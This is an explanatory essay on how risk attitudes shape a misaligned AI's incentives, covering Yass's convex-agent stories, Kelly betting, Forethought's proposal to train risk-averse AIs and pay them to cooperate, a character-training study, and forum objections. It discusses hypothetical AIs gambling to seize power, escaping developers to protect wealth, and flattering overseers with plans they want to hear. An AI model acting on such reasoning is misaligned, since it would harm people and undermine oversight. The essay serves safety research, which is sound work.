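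Mako Yass's forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024) discusses the attitude to risk that might be found in a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. It calls risk-averse agents concave and risk-seeking agents convex, after the shapes of their utility functions. In one of its stories, an AI whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources controls everything on Earth except one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The AI attacks anyway, with a 1-in-80-billion chance of success. A gain of just 37 units would justify those odds, because it would multiply the AI's utility by more than 80 billion.

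A commenter on the post finds this reassuring, because convex agents almost always destroy themselves by taking extreme risks, so people are very unlikely to meet a powerful one. Another comment suggests that the owner of the house could offer the AI a lottery with slightly better odds, on condition that it switches itself off if it loses, and that the AI would accept and almost certainly lose.

Some forum writers argue that an AI with logarithmic utility would be more dangerous than a risk-neutral one, because the risk-neutral AI would keep taking double-or-nothing bets until it failed, while the log maximizer would plan carefully and succeed in most futures. They add that the log maximizer would seem more capable and useful, which would encourage developers to choose it. Others reply that a failed gamble can also be disastrous, for instance if the AI tries something that could destroy the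 Earth.

Their argument works best for a single AI that keeps finding new gambles. If 100 AIs each make one independent attempt to seize power, with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. An AI also doesn't have to keep gambling after it wins. One commenter on Yass's post notes that a lottery usually needs another agent to play against, so an AI that had taken everyone's resources would have little reason to risk them. The commenter adds that a convex agent might expect resources to be limited, which would make it less reckless.

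Yass suggests two ways training could produce risk-seeking AIs. Developers may raise the reward for late improvements because progress gets harder, and in an evolutionary search, a tiny lead over the previous best can bring complete victory, as in contests where only the best result counts. Yass admits to not knowing enough about reinforcement learning to judge how likely training is to produce such AIs. Neither idea shows that a trained AI would keep taking such risks with money or power.

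### Why a risk-neutral agent need not mind losing

A risk-neutral agent could accept every theorem about selection and still stake everything on each flip of the 60% coin. It will almost certainly go broke, but its winnings in the few cases where it doesn't are large enough to raise its average wealth far above a Kelly bettor's.

A comment on Hanson's blog post *Evolved Desires* gives a more extreme example. In each of 3,000 periods, a population can either multiply by 100 for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of multiplying by 1,000. Gambling every time multiplies the expected population by at least 500^3000, compared with 100^3000 for the certain option. Yet if the bad result of the gamble is less than tenfold growth, the gamblers will almost surely end up with the smaller population, so a typical future would contain mostly descendants of the cautious group.

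We can therefore use selection to predict which agents will hold power in typical futures. Humans will live in only one future, so they have good reason to care about the typical ones. But a risk-neutral agent cares about expected resources, so the humans' concern gives it no reason to change its bets, just as Dick's near-certain lead gave Harriet no reason to copy him.

The agent's indifference depends on prizes that can keep growing. Suppose it can use at most 1,000 times its starting wealth and has unlimited time. If it stakes 20% of its wealth each round, it will almost surely reach the limit, after about 350 rounds on average. If it stakes everything each round, it has a 0.6% chance of reaching the limit, and its expected wealth is only about six times its starting wealth. A patient risk-neutral agent would then bet moderately, and its stakes could resemble a Kelly bettor's. With a short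 deadline, it would again bet more aggressively.

Rivals can have a similar effect. If the agent wants to maximize its expected share of combined wealth and its rival follows the Kelly rule, its best reply is to follow the rule too. Competition selects agents by how they bet, so the survivors could include agents that value resources linearly but follow the Kelly rule for strategic reasons. If such an agent later got a single chance at a very large prize, it might stop betting cautiously.

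### Paying cautious AIs to cooperate

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI attacks humanity depends on the expected utility it gets from cooperation compared with conflict. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill turn this into a proposal that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about the money and computing power they themselves control. If an AI turned out to be misaligned, people could then pay it to cooperate.

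The proposal's example is an AI with constant absolute risk aversion and the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay. This utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI an enormous fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its expected utility is then 0.5. If it cooperates, people promise it a payment, but it thinks they may break the promise. Write p for the chance that they pay and q for the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The AI prefers to cooperate if the payment is larger than

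100 × ln(p/(p − q)).

With p at 51% and q at 50%, the AI would need a payment of about $394, equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, $70 would be enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would demand about half the universe.

Paying a Kelly bettor to stay loyal would cost much more than paying this AI, because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Suppose a failed rebellion would leave the Kelly bettor with $1,000 and a successful one would give it $1,000 trillion. If success and failure were equally likely, it would want a guaranteed $1 billion to stay loyal. The risk attitude that does best at compounding wealth is therefore a poor one for an AI whose loyalty has to be bought.

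Forethought gives several reasons for choosing constant absolute risk aversion for an AI. Such an AI doesn't become bolder as it grows richer, and developers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much it owns or expects to earn. Samuelson's theorem about the lunch bet also applies, which means that many copies of the AI could not agree to act boldly together on the grounds that their independent risks would average out.

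A very risk-averse AI might steal a small sum if theft were more likely to succeed than cooperation was to pay off. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at the example setting, but would steal if it were about seven times as risk-averse. If it were instead 10,000 times less risk-averse than in the example, it would still accept a payment, but the amount required would rise to about $3.94 million.

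### What training has achieved so far

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil this attitude in four open models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put each description in a model's instructions. They then trained another copy of the same model, without the instructions, to imitate the instructed model on open-ended decisions about topics such as personal finance and charity. A model with the intended attitude should prefer a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

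Gemma models learned the character about as well as the instructed copies expressed it, while Qwen models learned much less on average. The best-trained Qwen models still chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time when Dhoot and colleagues changed the test's format, for example by asking for a tool call or replacing the odds with words. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. The comparison favours the new method because it uses the best of twelve versions of the description for each model. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

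As side effects, the larger Gemma model refused every favourable gamble near the point where the intended agent would be indifferent, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. In the Gemma models, the risk aversion carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to another user's money. This weak transfer may be an advantage, because Forethought wants AIs to be cautious with their own resources but not necessarily with their employers'.

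An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which Dhoot and colleagues summarize, found that risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomically high ones. In both studies, the models chose between hypothetical payoffs. The results show that training can change a model's answers, but they are weak evidence about what the model would do if it had a real chance to take power.

Forethought also proposes paying AIs real money during ordinary training, with payments sized so that reward and utility rise together. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the payments have to grow. If each success is worth a tenth of the AI's maximum utility, the AI earns $10.54 for the first success and $69.31 for the ninth. Training the AI to maximize expected reward would then also train it to maximize the expected utility of its pay. This can teach an attitude to risk only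 if tasks have more than two possible rewards, because on a pass-or-fail task the best action is the one most likely to pass, whatever the AI's attitude to risk.

### The cost in competition

An AI with the example utility function would compound its own wealth very poorly. On the 60% coin, it stakes the number of dollars s at which the possible gain and loss balance:

0.6 × e^(−0.01s) = 0.4 × e^(0.01s).

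The AI's optimal bet is about $20.27, whether it has $1,000 or $1 billion. It gains about $4 a round on average, whereas a Kelly bettor's wealth grows by a constant percentage. The table compares their typical wealth when each starts with $1,000.

| Rounds | Kelly bettor | AI with constant absolute risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7,490 | $1,405 |
| 500 | $23.6 million | $3,027 |
| 1,000 | $556 billion | $5,055 |

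If AIs that avoid risky investments competed with their own capital, market selection would leave them with almost none of the wealth. Forethought presents this as a safety feature, because such an AI could hardly take over gradually by saving its wages.

The problem would remain at a less risk-averse setting. At the setting that costs $3.94 million, the AI would stake about $203,000 on each bet. If it started with $1,000 and judged each bet separately, it would stake everything until it had at least that amount. Getting there would take eight wins in a row, which has a probability of 1.7%. The AI would therefore be reckless when poor, and it would be far too cautious when very rich because it would still stake only about $203,000.

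The cost matters less if the AI invests someone else's money. Forethought points out that hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund. Something similar would work for the coin. Suppose a fund's owner pays the AI k dollars multiplied by the change in the logarithm of the fund, and fines it when the fund falls. If the fund multiplies by R, the AI maximizes the average of

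−R^(−0.01k),

which is the utility function of an agent with a relative risk aversion of 1 + 0.01k. With k at $10, the AI stakes 18% of the fund, close to the Kelly share. With k at $100, it stakes 10%. A fixed salary on top would not affect its bets.

Competition between funds therefore need not eliminate cautious AIs, even though their own savings would hardly grow. Competition is more likely to eliminate them if AIs can own businesses and reinvest the profits. Forethought mentions economic rights for AIs as one way to make promises of payment credible, but those rights would also let less cautious AIs compound their wealth.

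### Objections to risk-averse AIs

In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Alex Mallen objects that an AI in charge of a company worth trillions of dollars has to take risks with its resources. Thornley replies that people are risk-averse about their own money and still run companies. The reply works as long as the AI sees the company's money as someone else's, rather than as its own wealth, and cares about the pay it gets for managing that money well.

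Steven Byrnes raises the problem of work that is hard to check, such as research on making later AIs safe. If people pay only for plans they like, the AI does best by telling them what they want to hear. Thornley proposes a basic payment for following instructions, plus a later bonus if the work proves good. But Thornley acknowledges that an AI with $500 already has 99.3% of its maximum utility, so no bonus could persuade it to propose a plan with even a 0.7% chance of losing the $500. Developers would have to convince it that it would still get the basic payment if people disliked its plan.

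Another commenter would rather have some risk-neutral AIs, because a failed takeover attempt would give people a convincing warning while the AIs were still weak. Thornley answers that this requires AIs with a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%. A reply in Forethought's newsletter argues that evidence of misalignment from a paid AI could serve as a warning without the damage. The commenter doubts that people would take this evidence as seriously as a takeover attempt, and adds that developers might keep retraining their models until they stopped accepting deals. That would select against the trait that made the models safe to employ, and perhaps in favour of more worrying motives.

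Wei Dai argues that once such an AI has enough money, it mainly wants to avoid losing it. Human error or a change in policy at the developer could always threaten that money, so the AI might eventually prefer to escape and protect its wealth itself. Thornley replies that at any moment the AI cares mostly about its next $400 or so, which it is likely to receive before any such loss, while a failed escape would put that money at risk. This reply depends on the wage continuing to arrive and on the AI being able to rely on the developer more than on a successful escape.

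According to a later comment, an AI that becomes capable of seizing power may expect others to reach the same point within days, so waiting would not be safe even for a very cautious AI. In Forethought's formula, a rival that might take over reduces the AI's chance of ever being paid. If the chance of a successful rebellion stays at 50%, the required payment rises from $70 when the AI is 99% sure of being paid to $622 when it is 50.1% sure. When that chance falls to 50%, no payment is large enough. Rivals would also make the AI's own rebellion less likely to succeed, so the effect of competition depends on which of the two chances falls further.
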